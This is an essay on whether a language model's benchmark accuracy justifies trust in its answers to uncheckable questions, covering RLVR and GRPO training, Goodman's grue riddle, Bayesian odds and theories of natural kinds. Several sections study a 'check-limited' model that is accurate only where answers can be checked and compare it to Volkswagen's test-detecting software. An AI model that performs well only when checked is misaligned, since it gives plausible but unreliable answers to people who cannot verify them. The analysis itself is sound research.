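# What a model's training tells us about its accuracy on questions nobody can check

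## The question and the way models are rewarded for correct answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. People now consult these models about mathematics, medicine, law and many other subjects. They usually measure a model's accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the replies. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. If someone then asks it whether a certain Alpine glacier will have disappeared by 2060 and it answers yes, nobody can yet check whether that answer is correct.

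The glacier question is not a random draw from the pool that supplied the other 1,000, because that pool held only questions that somebody could mark. If it were, the measured 95% would apply to it, give or take about 1.4 percentage points of sampling error. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones of ordinary work. His evidence, on the length of the research tasks that models complete inside AI companies, supports the point about selection but doesn't show how much accuracy changes when nobody can mark the answers.

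The question is whether knowing how developers trained the model can justify expecting an accuracy near 95% on the glacier question and others like it. In other fields, knowledge of causes helps justify similar expectations. A chemist who has measured a few copper wires expects the next one to conduct electricity about as well, partly because she knows what makes copper conduct. Philosophers call the inference from examined cases to unexamined ones projection, and Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that a run of favourable cases is not enough to justify it. For the model, the obvious place to look for a cause is training, because training made it answer as it does.

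High scores on checkable questions are now common. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study cited in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A benchmark can be saturated while models still fail some of its tasks. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) point out that the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, solved only 76–80% of the tasks in April 2026, yet no statistical test could separate them.

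### Three ways for a claim to be uncheckable

In this report, a claim is checkable if people can now find out whether it is true, with acceptable effort and expense, and without relying on the model that made it. Asking the same model whether it was right therefore doesn't count as checking. An uncheckable claim is still true or false, but nobody can now find out which under these conditions.

Some claims cannot be checked yet because the events that would settle them have not happened. The claim about the glacier is one of these, as is any other forecast before its date. (Some philosophers deny that a statement about the future is already true or false, but to count right answers we only need events to settle the matter eventually.) These claims become checkable with time, but often only after the answer is needed. For example, a town that draws its water from the glacier has to decide about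 a reservoir long before 2060.

Other claims have a recognised method of checking, but it is too expensive or there are too few experts to carry it out. Examples are whether a 300-page proof contains a gap and whether a drug lengthens life when people take it for thirty years. The effort of checking also limits ordinary benchmarks. According to Dong and colleagues, a program meant to reliably separate good answers from bad ones is slow to write and still often wrong, and the developers of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, spent twice as much effort per task on the marking as on the task itself. Dong and colleagues also cite two analyses from 2026 which argue that answer keys for hard questions become unaffordable or impossible once models know more than the people who write the keys. Mathematics may already have too few people to check its results. The LessWrong post *Math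 used to be strangely hard for LLMs* relays a remark by Alexander Gerko, the founder of a trading firm, that there are not enough mathematicians to work through the results that AI has already helped to produce. That is one observer's impression and not a count, but it fits this kind of claim, where a definite standard of correctness exists and nobody has the time to apply it.

Specialists also have no agreed method for settling some questions, such as whether an octopus feels pain or which of several causes did most to bring down the Bronze Age palaces of Greece. They disagree about both the answer and what evidence would decide it, so more time or money won't help until they agree on a method.

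A claim can be uncheckable for more than one reason. A thirty-year drug trial, for example, is both expensive and slow. Uncheckable claims can also become checkable. A forecast made in 2020 about 2025 can be checked now, and a new instrument can make an expensive measurement cheap.

An unsolved question can still have checkable answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. There was no answer key, because nobody knew the answers, but Lean can check any proof a model submits. (GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, so there are checkable questions that the best systems still can't answer.) If a model states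 that one of these conjectures is true but gives no proof, the statement is uncheckable, so whether a claim can be checked may depend on what the model submits with it.

Some requests have no true answer. A wedding toast can be good or bad but not accurate, so a model's accuracy on other questions cannot carry over to it. Engineers often group such requests with questions like the glacier one. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls open-ended conversation "non-verifiable" because it has no reference answer and its quality depends on what people prefer. The glacier question has no reference answer either, but its answer does not depend on anyone's preference. People dispute whether some questions, including moral ones, have true answers. Those questions belong with the claims that lack an agreed procedure if they have true answers, and with the toast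 otherwise.

### From predicting text to rewarding correct answers

Developers begin by training a network to predict text. They split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gives a high probability to each token in view of the tokens before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole text s as a product:

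p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_k | s₁, …, s_{k−1})

Training searches for the parameters that make the observed writing most probable, and the result is called a base model. The training objective contains no term for truth, but much of the writing is true, and a network has to learn many facts to predict it well. A base model also doesn't reliably answer questions. In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions usually come in lists.

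To get answers, developers usually then train the network on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies. The network is still trained to predict one token at a time, but the text is now the kind of reply developers want.

Training on preferences comes next. People read two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each reply y to a request x a score r(x, y). The standard assumption is that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

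P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty if it drifts far from the original model. In a cheaper variant, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, another language model replaces the people who compare replies.

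Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and this answer was preferred. It was also accurate, but the training data records only the preference. People can just as easily choose between two answers about a glacier in 2060, so preference rewards also apply to answers that nobody has checked.

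The stage that bears most directly on measured accuracy is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Here a check takes the place of the judge. Developers collect questions whose answers they already hold, most prominently in mathematics, or programming tasks that come with tests. A verifier, which is usually a short program, marks each reply. Yin and colleagues define the reward as follows:

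r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) matches a(x), and 0 otherwise

In this formula, x is the question, y is the model's whole reply, ans(y) is the final answer the verifier extracts from it, and a(x) is the reference answer. When answers come in too many forms for a simple rule to check, the verifier can be a small language model. One such verifier in their experiments gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when it finds no final answer. Both kinds of verifier make mistakes, which affects what the training rewards.

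This order of stages is simplified. Verma notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning, then on a selection of the model's best outputs, and then with reinforcement learning again. Developers who have a reliable way to check answers sometimes skip the preference stage.

### One step of RLVR

A common form of RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose a model writes eight separate replies to a competition problem whose reference answer is 204. The replies differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability. If two replies end in 204 and six end in something else, the verifier gives the two a 1 and the six a 0.

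A bare score of 1 does not show how large a change to make, since a correct reply to an easy problem is nothing unusual. GRPO therefore compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 2/8, or 0.25. For scores of 0 and 1 the variance is the mean times one minus the mean, which gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct reply has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73. Each wrong reply has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones cancel exactly, so the step moves probability from one kind of reply to the other and does not favour replies in general. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

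If p is the share of correct replies, the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for a correct reply and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. The size of the push thus depends on how rare the result was within the group:

| Correct replies out of 8 | Advantage of a correct reply | Advantage of a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
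| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight replies get the same score, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Verma reports a first attempt at RLVR in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for any of the model's replies to pass the check.

The last part of the step changes the parameters. For each token in each reply, the training program divides the token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the reply's advantage. It adjusts the parameters to increase the sum of these products, which makes tokens from the two correct replies more probable and tokens from the six wrong replies less probable. A limit, typically a 20% change in a token's probability in either direction, keeps one batch from changing the model too much. For example, a token in a correct reply that began at a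 probability of 0.30 no longer affects the update once it reaches 0.36. Every token in a reply has the same advantage, including the tokens in the working, which the verifier did not grade.

Then the model writes new replies to new problems and the cycle repeats. Comparing replies within a group is one of several options. Yin and colleagues drew a single reply per question and used an extra network to estimate its expected score. Their runs were small, with 5,000 questions and 60 rounds of 1,024 replies each, and took about three hours on eight graphics processors for a model with four billion parameters. Commercial developers work on a far larger scale, but they use the same form of reward signal.

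### Where the reward has no value

Every number in the example depends on the reference answer 204. The glacier question has no reference answer, so the verifier can't score the reply, and without a score there is no group mean, no advantage and no adjustment. Liu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both state that RLVR applies only where somebody can verify the output. A proof assistant can check a formal proof and a test can check a piece of code without a stored answer, but neither can check a bare statement about 2060.

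An uncheckable question gets no reward, not even a zero, so developers who rely on a verifier have to leave it out of the training set. A zero would still affect training, because in a group of replies with mixed rewards it pushes the model away from the reply that received it. With the question left out, RLVR does not directly push the model's answer about the glacier towards the truth or away from it.

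RLVR on competition problems probably also affects the model's answers about the glacier indirectly. The model uses the same parameters for both, so a change that makes the answer 204 more probable may also alter what it writes about ice. It may have become more careful in general, or only better at competition problems. The reward is the same in both cases, because RLVR never checked whether an answer about the glacier was correct.

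The measured accuracy has the same limit, because a question can be used in a benchmark or in RLVR only if somebody can mark the reply. The 950 correct answers and the rewards that helped to produce them therefore all come from checkable questions. A model that had learned to be right only on such questions could have given the same correct answers and earned the same rewards.

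## Why a record of correct answers does not settle the matter

Two very different models could have produced the same 950 correct answers. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) is about evidence of this kind. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. We can define a new word, "grue", using a future date such as 1 January 2050. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does.

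A stone is grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. People examined all the known emeralds before 2050 and found them green, so those stones are also grue. The same unbroken run of favourable cases is therefore the evidence for both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two claims disagree about an emerald first dug up in 2051, which will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is. (No stone has to change colour, because if all emeralds are grue, the ones that stay in the ground until 2051 are already blue.) Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, admits that the example is unfortunate, because an emerald is by definition a green beryl, but keeps it out of respect for tradition.

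Nobody thinks that emeralds are grue, but it is hard to say what is wrong with inferring that they are, since it has the same form as the good inference that they are green. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts a more ordinary pair of cases from Goodman. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think the others are. Goodman called a property projectible when examined cases give good reason to expect it in unexamined ones, and his riddle is what makes some properties projectible and others not.

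### The same construction for a model's answers

Here are two hypotheses about the model with 950 correct answers out of 1,000:

- The model is accurate if it tends to answer correctly about 95% of the time, whether or not a check applies to the question.
- The model is check-limited accurate if it tends to answer correctly about 95% of the time where a check applies, and to give merely plausible answers elsewhere.

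A question is checkable if people could establish whether the model's answer is true at the time the model gives it. An answer is merely plausible if a reader who couldn't check it would find it believable. Some merely plausible answers will be true, because the truth often sounds plausible, but a model that gives them is right only as often as plausible answers happen to be true. Uncheckable questions may also be harder than checkable ones, so the comparison between them assumes similar difficulty.

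Every benchmark answer could be checked, so under both hypotheses the model had a 95% chance of getting each question right. The 950 correct answers and 50 mistakes therefore fit both hypotheses equally well. The hypotheses differ only on questions like the one about the glacier, where nobody can check the answer.

Forecasts are a partial exception. If a model answered a question in 2024 about an event in 2025, no check applied when it answered, but people can check the answer now. A good record on such questions would count against check-limited accuracy as defined above, but not against the slightly different hypothesis that the model answers correctly wherever a check applies or will apply within a few years. That hypothesis still predicts merely plausible answers about whether an octopus feels pain.

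### The odds after ten correct answers

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the tie exact. Write A for the hypothesis that the model is accurate, C for the hypothesis that it is check-limited accurate, and E for the marked answers. Then:

P(A | E) / P(C | E) = [P(A) / P(C)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | C)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after we see the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before we see it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

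Suppose we initially think plain accuracy is nine times as probable as check-limited accuracy, and the model then answers ten questions correctly. That result has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 9 to 1. Ten thousand correct answers would have a tiny probability, but it would be the same under both hypotheses, so the odds would not change. Sober derives the same result for emeralds in *No Model, No Inference*. Both generalisations imply that the examined stones are green, so any difference in their final probabilities must come from a difference in their prior probabilities.

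The ten answers do teach us something, as a third hypothesis makes clear. Suppose we had thought it most likely that the model was mediocre and right only half the time on every kind of question:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of ten correct answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9% | 0.599 | 88.7% |
| Check-limited accurate | 1% | 0.599 | 9.9% |
| Mediocre | 90% | 0.001 | 1.4% |

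The record nearly rules out mediocrity, and it multiplies the probabilities of plain accuracy and check-limited accuracy by the same factor. Plain accuracy gains more percentage points, rising from 9% to almost 89%, only because it started higher. Sober proves that this holds for green and grue as well. The large rise may be why a long run of correct answers seems to be such good evidence of general accuracy.

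Sober also separates support for a generalisation from support for a prediction about the next case. Imagine filling an urn with 1,000 balls from a source that is half green and half red, then drawing 250 of them and finding all 250 green. It is now much more probable than before that all 1,000 balls are green, since only 750 balls could still prove otherwise. The chance that the next ball is green is still one half, because the colours of the balls already drawn had no influence on the colours of the others. (Sober puts each ball back after drawing it. The chance then rises to about 60%, because a ball already seen may come up again, so his point strictly requires leaving the balls out.)

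A record of correct answers could make it more probable that a model is right about everything without making it more probable that the model is right about the glacier. The record raises the second probability only if some process links the marked answers to the unmarked ones. The model uses the same parameters for both, but so would a model that is accurate only on questions that can be checked.

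How far we can trust the model's answer about the glacier depends on the prior odds. Suppose a check-limited model is right about 60% of the time on uncheckable yes-or-no questions. At odds of 9 to 1 against the model being check-limited, the chance that its answer is correct is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. At even odds it is 77.5%. The 1,000 marked answers give no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

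### Entrenchment and simplicity

Goodman's answer to the riddle was entrenchment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entrenchment measures how often people have used a word to make predictions about unexamined cases. People have done this with "green" for thousands of years and never with "grue", so we should use "green" in our predictions.

Plain accuracy does much better on this test, because people have long relied on accurate thermometers, maps and witnesses beyond the cases they had checked. But those successes had causes of their own. Someone who calibrates a mercury thermometer in ice and in boiling water can trust it at 37 degrees because mercury expands almost evenly in between. The history of the word "accurate" gives no reason to think that a language model has a comparable cause for accuracy on unchecked questions. Sober objects more generally that he cannot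 see why people's use of a word should be evidence for a hypothesis. The philosopher Paul Teller complained that entrenchment would keep science from ever confirming hypotheses stated in new terms, which is a serious drawback when the things we want to describe are only a few years old.

Other philosophers favour words for natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature whatever people call them. Roberts has a counterexample to any rule that settles a conflict in favour of the more natural word. Explorers find a cave full of assorted objects. About 90% of them are green, and about 90% once belonged to Henrietta Jackson, who never owned a green motorcycle. An assistant then brings out a motorcycle under a sheet. Going by the first percentage, it is probably green, and going by the second, it was probably hers, but it can't be both. "Green" is a far more natural description than "once owned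 by Henrietta Jackson", but Roberts thinks we should be no more than 50% confident in either, and this seems right.

Plain accuracy also looks simpler in our language, since its definition needs no separate clause for questions without a check, but Goodman saw that this kind of simplicity depends on the language. An object is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before then and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which they could define as "grue if someone examines it before 2050, and otherwise bleen".

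We can do the same with models by calling a model K if it is correct where a check applies and merely plausible elsewhere, and L if it is merely plausible where a check applies and correct elsewhere. An accurate model then answers like a K model where a check applies and like an L model elsewhere, so if we start from K and L, the definition of "accurate" has to mention whether a check applies.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that this trick works on any theory, however complicated. We can invent a symbol Ξ that stands for all the theory's assumptions together and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which looks like a single assumption. He therefore requires every theory to come with a list of the quantities assumed to be directly measurable. Measuring such a quantity must give a central value with an unbroken range of error around it, which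 artificial quantities like Ξ generally don't allow. A theory's complexity is then that of its simplest acceptable formulation.

It isn't clear that this remedy favours plain accuracy. On uncheckable questions, we can measure an answer's plausibility by asking readers whether it convinces them, but nobody can now measure its correctness. Scorzato also aims only to describe which theories scientists accept as legitimate. He says that a solution to the riddle should not have to show that those theories are likely to succeed, but a town deciding about a reservoir needs to know whether they are.

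Sober denies that simplicity is ever in itself a reason to believe a hypothesis. When the simpler hypothesis is more probable, he argues, some fact about the world makes it so, and once we state that fact we no longer need to mention simplicity. For example, training might tend to produce simple dispositions, and plain accuracy might be simple for a network to acquire. Both would be facts about training, and we would have to study training to establish them.

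### Replies that rely on knowledge of the world

Sober thinks we can favour green over grue only by making assumptions about the world that go beyond our observations. We expect emeralds to share a colour because we think they share a physical structure and that structure determines colour. People who know nothing about how emeralds get their colour cannot tell whether past stones are evidence about the next one. Some philosophers would say that this begs the question, because the assumption about structure also covers unexamined stones. Sober accepts that it covers them and thinks no answer can avoid such an assumption. On this view, the model's record favours plain accuracy only if we also know something about how the model came to answer as it does.

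Other replies seem to require less. If nobody had examined a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes philosophers who use this contrast by what they require. Frank Jackson requires that we know such facts, Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm require only that we believe them, and Peter Godfrey-Smith requires that they be true. The corresponding question is whether the model would still have answered a benchmark question correctly if nobody could have checked the answer. In one sense it would, since it writes the answer before anyone marks it. But if nobody could ever have checked questions of that kind, developers could not have rewarded correct answers to them in training, and the model might now answer them differently. We know that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour, but we don't know that the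 model would give the same answers without those rewards.

Roberts argues that the inference to grue fails because of how the property relates to the sample. People examined every emerald in our sample before 2050, which is not true of most emeralds, and nobody can find out whether a stone is grue without finding out whether someone examined it before 2050. The inference to green does not have this problem. This test also favors plain accuracy, because we can mark an answer as correct without first asking whether the question is one people can check.

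However, Roberts accepts that further information can defeat such inferences. If most Swedes are socialists, he says, we may infer that a Swede called Petersen probably is one, but not after we learn that he belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society, which admires a novelist who championed capitalism. What we know about RLVR may be information of this kind. Developers could reward correct answers to questions like the marked ones but not to questions like the glacier one, so we have a specific reason to doubt that the marked questions are typical.

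### The line that governed the rewards

Unlike check-limited accuracy, grue is a hypothesis to which we can safely give almost no prior probability. Traces of chromium or vanadium make an emerald green, and nothing in the crystal depends on whether someone digs it up before or after 2050.

Training treated checkable and uncheckable questions differently. RLVR rewarded correct answers only on questions that could be checked. The model's answers to other questions came from text prediction, any indirect effects of RLVR, and often training on people's preferences. A person who cannot check two answers can only choose the one that seems better. We can therefore describe how training might produce a model that gives correct answers to checkable questions and merely plausible answers to the rest. Nobody can describe a comparable process that would make emeralds grue.

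Rewards could have made a model accurate only on questions people can check, but that possibility is not evidence that they did. Text prediction also did not distinguish between questions people can check and questions they can't, because it treats a sentence about arithmetic and a sentence about glaciers in the same way. Still, anyone who wants to dismiss check-limited accuracy as quickly as grue has to argue that the rewards did not have this effect.

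### Checkability is a fact about people

Whether a question can be checked depends on people's instruments and budgets, so a question can become checkable overnight without any change to the model's parameters. It may therefore seem that checkability has nothing to do with how a network works, and that a model could not respond to it at all.

However, a system can respond to something indirectly, by relying on signs that usually accompany it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced exhaust pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. US regulators explained in 2015 that the software detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training could produce a similar dependence without anyone intending it. Checkable questions tend to come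 from certain subjects, have a certain format and require a single final answer. The competition problem whose answer was 204 had all these features, whereas the glacier question includes a future date and comes from a subject with few answer keys.

These signs are imperfect, so some versions of the rival hypothesis can be tested. Suppose that under one version the model is 95% accurate on questions that ask for a single final answer but only 60% accurate on questions that invite an essay, while under plain accuracy it is 95% accurate on both. Some essay questions can be checked, such as why a certain bridge collapsed, when an inquiry has established the cause. If the model answers ten out of ten such questions correctly, the likelihood ratio is 0.95¹⁰ / 0.60¹⁰, or about 99, and prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of plain accuracy become about 890 to 1. A record of correct answers can therefore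 be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model relies on format.

It is harder to test in this way whether a model's accuracy depends on the subject of the question. If a model is inaccurate on questions about what animals feel, there may be few checkable questions similar enough to reveal it. The original hypothesis was that a model is accurate on exactly the questions people can check when it answers. Only answers that become checkable later, such as forecasts, can count against this hypothesis. But we know of no way for a network to track which questions people can check, so we can dismiss the hypothesis for the same reason as grue. That reason comes from what we know about networks, not from the record of correct answers.

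The prior odds themselves depend on causes. Sober doubts that a scientific theory has an objective prior probability, because nobody drew the laws of nature from an urn. But chance does play a part in producing a trained model, since developers start the network with random parameters and the model picks its tokens partly at random during RLVR. Odds of 9 to 1 could therefore mean that repeating the same training many times would produce nine accurate models for every check-limited one. Nobody could count the two kinds by marking benchmark answers, because both would earn the same marks. To estimate the odds, we would have to know how training acts on a network and which disposition it tends to produce.

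## What makes projection reliable: causal mechanisms and natural kinds

A chemist needs to measure only one clean copper wire to know roughly how well every other one conducts. Its conductivity at room temperature is about 58 million siemens per metre, wherever the ore was mined. Each copper atom has one outer electron that comes away easily, and in the solid metal these electrons drift through a regular lattice of atoms. Another piece of pure copper has the same atoms in the same lattice, so it conducts about equally well.

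Jewellers use the word "jade" for two different minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron. Both are tough and often green, and people carved them for thousands of years before the mineralogist Alexis Damour distinguished them in 1863. Suppose a collector measures fifty pieces of jade from Myanmar, all of them jadeite, and finds that each has a density close to 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. She expects the same of a piece of jade from New Zealand, but she is wrong because that piece is nephrite, which has a density of about 3.0. Measuring five thousand more pieces of jadeite from Myanmar would not have corrected her expectation.

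The difference between the two cases is an old problem, which *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) traces to John Locke in the seventeenth century. Locke saw, as Sober does with emeralds, that we can project a power from some samples to others only if we have reason to think their fine structure is similar. But he believed that people could not discover this structure and had to sort substances by appearance, which Boyd points out would make general knowledge of substances impossible. Chemists solved the problem by learning about the structure and changing their categories to match it.

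A model's correct answers may resemble samples of copper, which are all the same substance, or pieces of jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If one process produces the model's answers about both algebra and glaciers, a good record in algebra is some guide to its accuracy about glaciers. But if the model is accurate only on questions people can check, the 950 correct answers are a poor guide to the rest, just as fifty jadeite stones from Myanmar are a poor guide to nephrite.

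### Clusters, copies and causal networks

Copper is an easy case because all pure samples have the same structure. Members of a biological species vary, yet biologists project from one tiger to another with fair success. Boyd's theory of natural kinds covers such cases by treating them as homeostatic property clusters. Each cluster is defined by a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. (A homeostatic process keeps something steady, as sweating does for body temperature.) No member needs every property in the cluster, so a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. In species that reproduce sexually, one such mechanism is interbreeding, which spreads genes through the population and keeps its members similar. Because new species form gradually, some animals don't clearly belong to one species or another, and Boyd thinks a definition that removed these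 borderline cases would mislead biologists.

Boyd also holds what he later called the accommodation thesis, that we can project successfully only if we fit our categories to the causal structure of the world. His examples are genes and fish forks. Biologists use the category "gene" to predict and explain, so they have to revise its definition as they learn more about heredity. Nobody predicts much from something being a fish fork, so people can define the term as they please. On this view, "accurate" is a useful description of a model only if some mechanism makes correct answers on different subjects occur together, including subjects where nobody can check the answers. If we found two mechanisms, we should split the category, as mineralogists did with jade.

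Ruth Millikan describes historical or copied kinds, whose members are similar because they are copies. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, lists three features of these kinds. People or natural processes produce the members from one another or from a common model, this happens in the same historical environment, and the members have some function that makes further copying more likely. Millikan's examples include dogs, doctors and the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. A mechanic who knows where the battery is in one 1969 Valiant knows where to look in the next, because the factory built both from the same drawings. Millikan contrasts these kinds with "eternal" ones like the chemical elements, whose members are similar because of the laws of nature.

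Language models fit Millikan's account very well in one respect. Every copy of a released model has the same parameters, so a test of one copy is a test of all of them. This justifies projecting from one copy to another, but the glacier case requires projecting from one question to another. That would require the answers themselves to be copies from a reliable source. A model that reproduces a good chemistry textbook will be right about whatever the textbook covers, but no book can yet record whether the glacier will still be there in 2060.

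Khalidi thinks natural kinds depend on causes, but not always on a mechanism of Boyd's sort. Gold's atomic structure, for example, simply causes its melting point, and no feedback process keeps the two together. He distinguishes a kind's core properties from the derivative properties they cause. Gold's core properties are an atomic number of 79 and a mass number in the narrow range that gives a stable nucleus. When many such atoms come together under ordinary conditions, these properties cause a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre, a melting point of 1,337 kelvin and the familiar colour.

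Khalidi draws these relations as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. We can project along the arrows, from atomic number to melting point, or against them, from melting point to atomic number. We can also project between two effects of the same cause. Somebody who knows that a lump of metal has exactly the colour, lustre and softness of gold can predict its melting point, although none of these properties causes the melting point. Dirt has no such network. Sand, oil and soot all count as dirt when they are in the wrong place, but they share nothing else that we could use to make predictions.

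On Khalidi's account, inferring a model's accuracy about glaciers from its algebra score requires a core property, perhaps a capacity to weigh evidence soundly, that causes correct answers about both. The algebra score would then be evidence about the glacier answers, just as gold's colour is evidence about its melting point. The inference fails if the capacity behind the algebra answers has no influence on the glacier answers.

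### Stability without a mechanism

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, agrees with Boyd that many kinds are clusters of properties, but argues that mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary for projecting within them. He illustrates why they aren't sufficient with the thermostat in his guest room. It is a perfect example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the room warm only while it has power, so a guest who knows only that the room has a thermostat cannot count on a warm night. A robot could switch the thermostat back on whenever it failed, but then someone would have to keep the robot working.

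Slater offers a counterexample to the claim that reliable projection requires a causal mechanism. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical, so biologists can project many properties from one species to the other, even though the two do not interbreed. They remain similar because they have a common ancestry and little has happened to make them diverge. Slater doubts that this absence of disturbance is a mechanism in any useful sense.

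He proposes that what matters is the stability of the cluster, whatever its cause. Let [φ] be a cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T, and let [φ₁], [φ₂] and so on be smaller groups of properties from that cluster. The cluster is stable when, for anything x and for many of these smaller groups:

■(([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …)

The double arrow means that if x has the smaller group of properties, it probably has the cluster, though not necessarily every property in it. The square means that these connections would survive the changes in circumstances that matter to the people making the inference. Slater takes an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists believed that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because nobody in the small group that crossed from Siberia happened to carry the variant for type B. The pattern might have been different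 if different weather had changed who crossed twelve thousand years ago. But an emergency doctor only needs to know whether it would still hold if the ambulance came sooner or she gave a different dose, and it would.

For a model, the properties could be accuracy in arithmetic, chemistry, law, climate science and the study of animal minds. Slater's account requires that accuracy in some of these subjects make accuracy in the others probable, and that this connection withstand the changes we care about. It doesn't require any particular mechanism, so accuracy across these subjects can more easily count as a stable cluster. But it's no easier to tell whether it is one, because nobody can now check the model's answers about what animals feel. Slater allows that finding a mechanism may be an important part of establishing that a cluster is stable. His account of natural kinds may therefore be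 right and still not show how we could do without causal knowledge here. Even in the blood-type case, the doctor's confidence about the next patient depends a good deal on what biologists know about inheritance.

Slater also discusses Carl Craver's point that it is often unclear whether two processes are instances of one mechanism or of two. We could say that a model answers questions about algebra and glaciers by one mechanism, because it uses the same parameters for both, or by two, because different parts of the network might contribute most to each answer. Saying that "the same mechanism" produces both answers therefore settles very little unless we also say what causes the algebra answers to be correct and whether that cause is present when the model writes about glaciers.

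Projectibilists avoid these disputes by holding that a category's naturalness is simply the extent to which people can use it to make successful projections. Even if that is a good definition, calling accuracy a natural property of a model then only repeats that we can project it, and cannot be a reason for doing so. A projectibilist would need a record of successful projections to the uncheckable questions themselves, which nobody can compile. Khalidi accepts that every natural kind supports projection but denies that this is enough to make something a natural kind. The description "yellow, shiny and malleable", made precise enough to exclude fool's gold, supports predictions about melting points, but a chemist still wants to know what causes those properties to occur together.

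### Random samples and kinds

Some projections need no natural kind. If a railway company drew 1,000 items at random from a warehouse of lost property and found metal in 300 of them, it could conclude that about 30% of everything in the warehouse contains metal, give or take three percentage points. This inference depends on the random draw, so it works even though lost umbrellas, violins and lunch boxes have no common structure. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce calls a selection random if it would in the long run take every object in the collection as often as every other, and likewise every sequence of objects. He thought that induction from such samples, where possible, was far more certain than any other sort.

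Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Induction, Samples, and Kinds" (2011) distinguishes two ways of generalizing. If we infer from a random sample, the sample's size and how we drew it matter, but whether the category is a natural one does not. We can also infer from a kind, and then a single case may be enough, even if we didn't choose it at random. A chemist testing whether copper conducts electricity can use any piece from the nearest shelf. Measuring 999 more pieces would protect her against a faulty instrument or an impure sample, but it would add little to her reasons for thinking that copper conducts.

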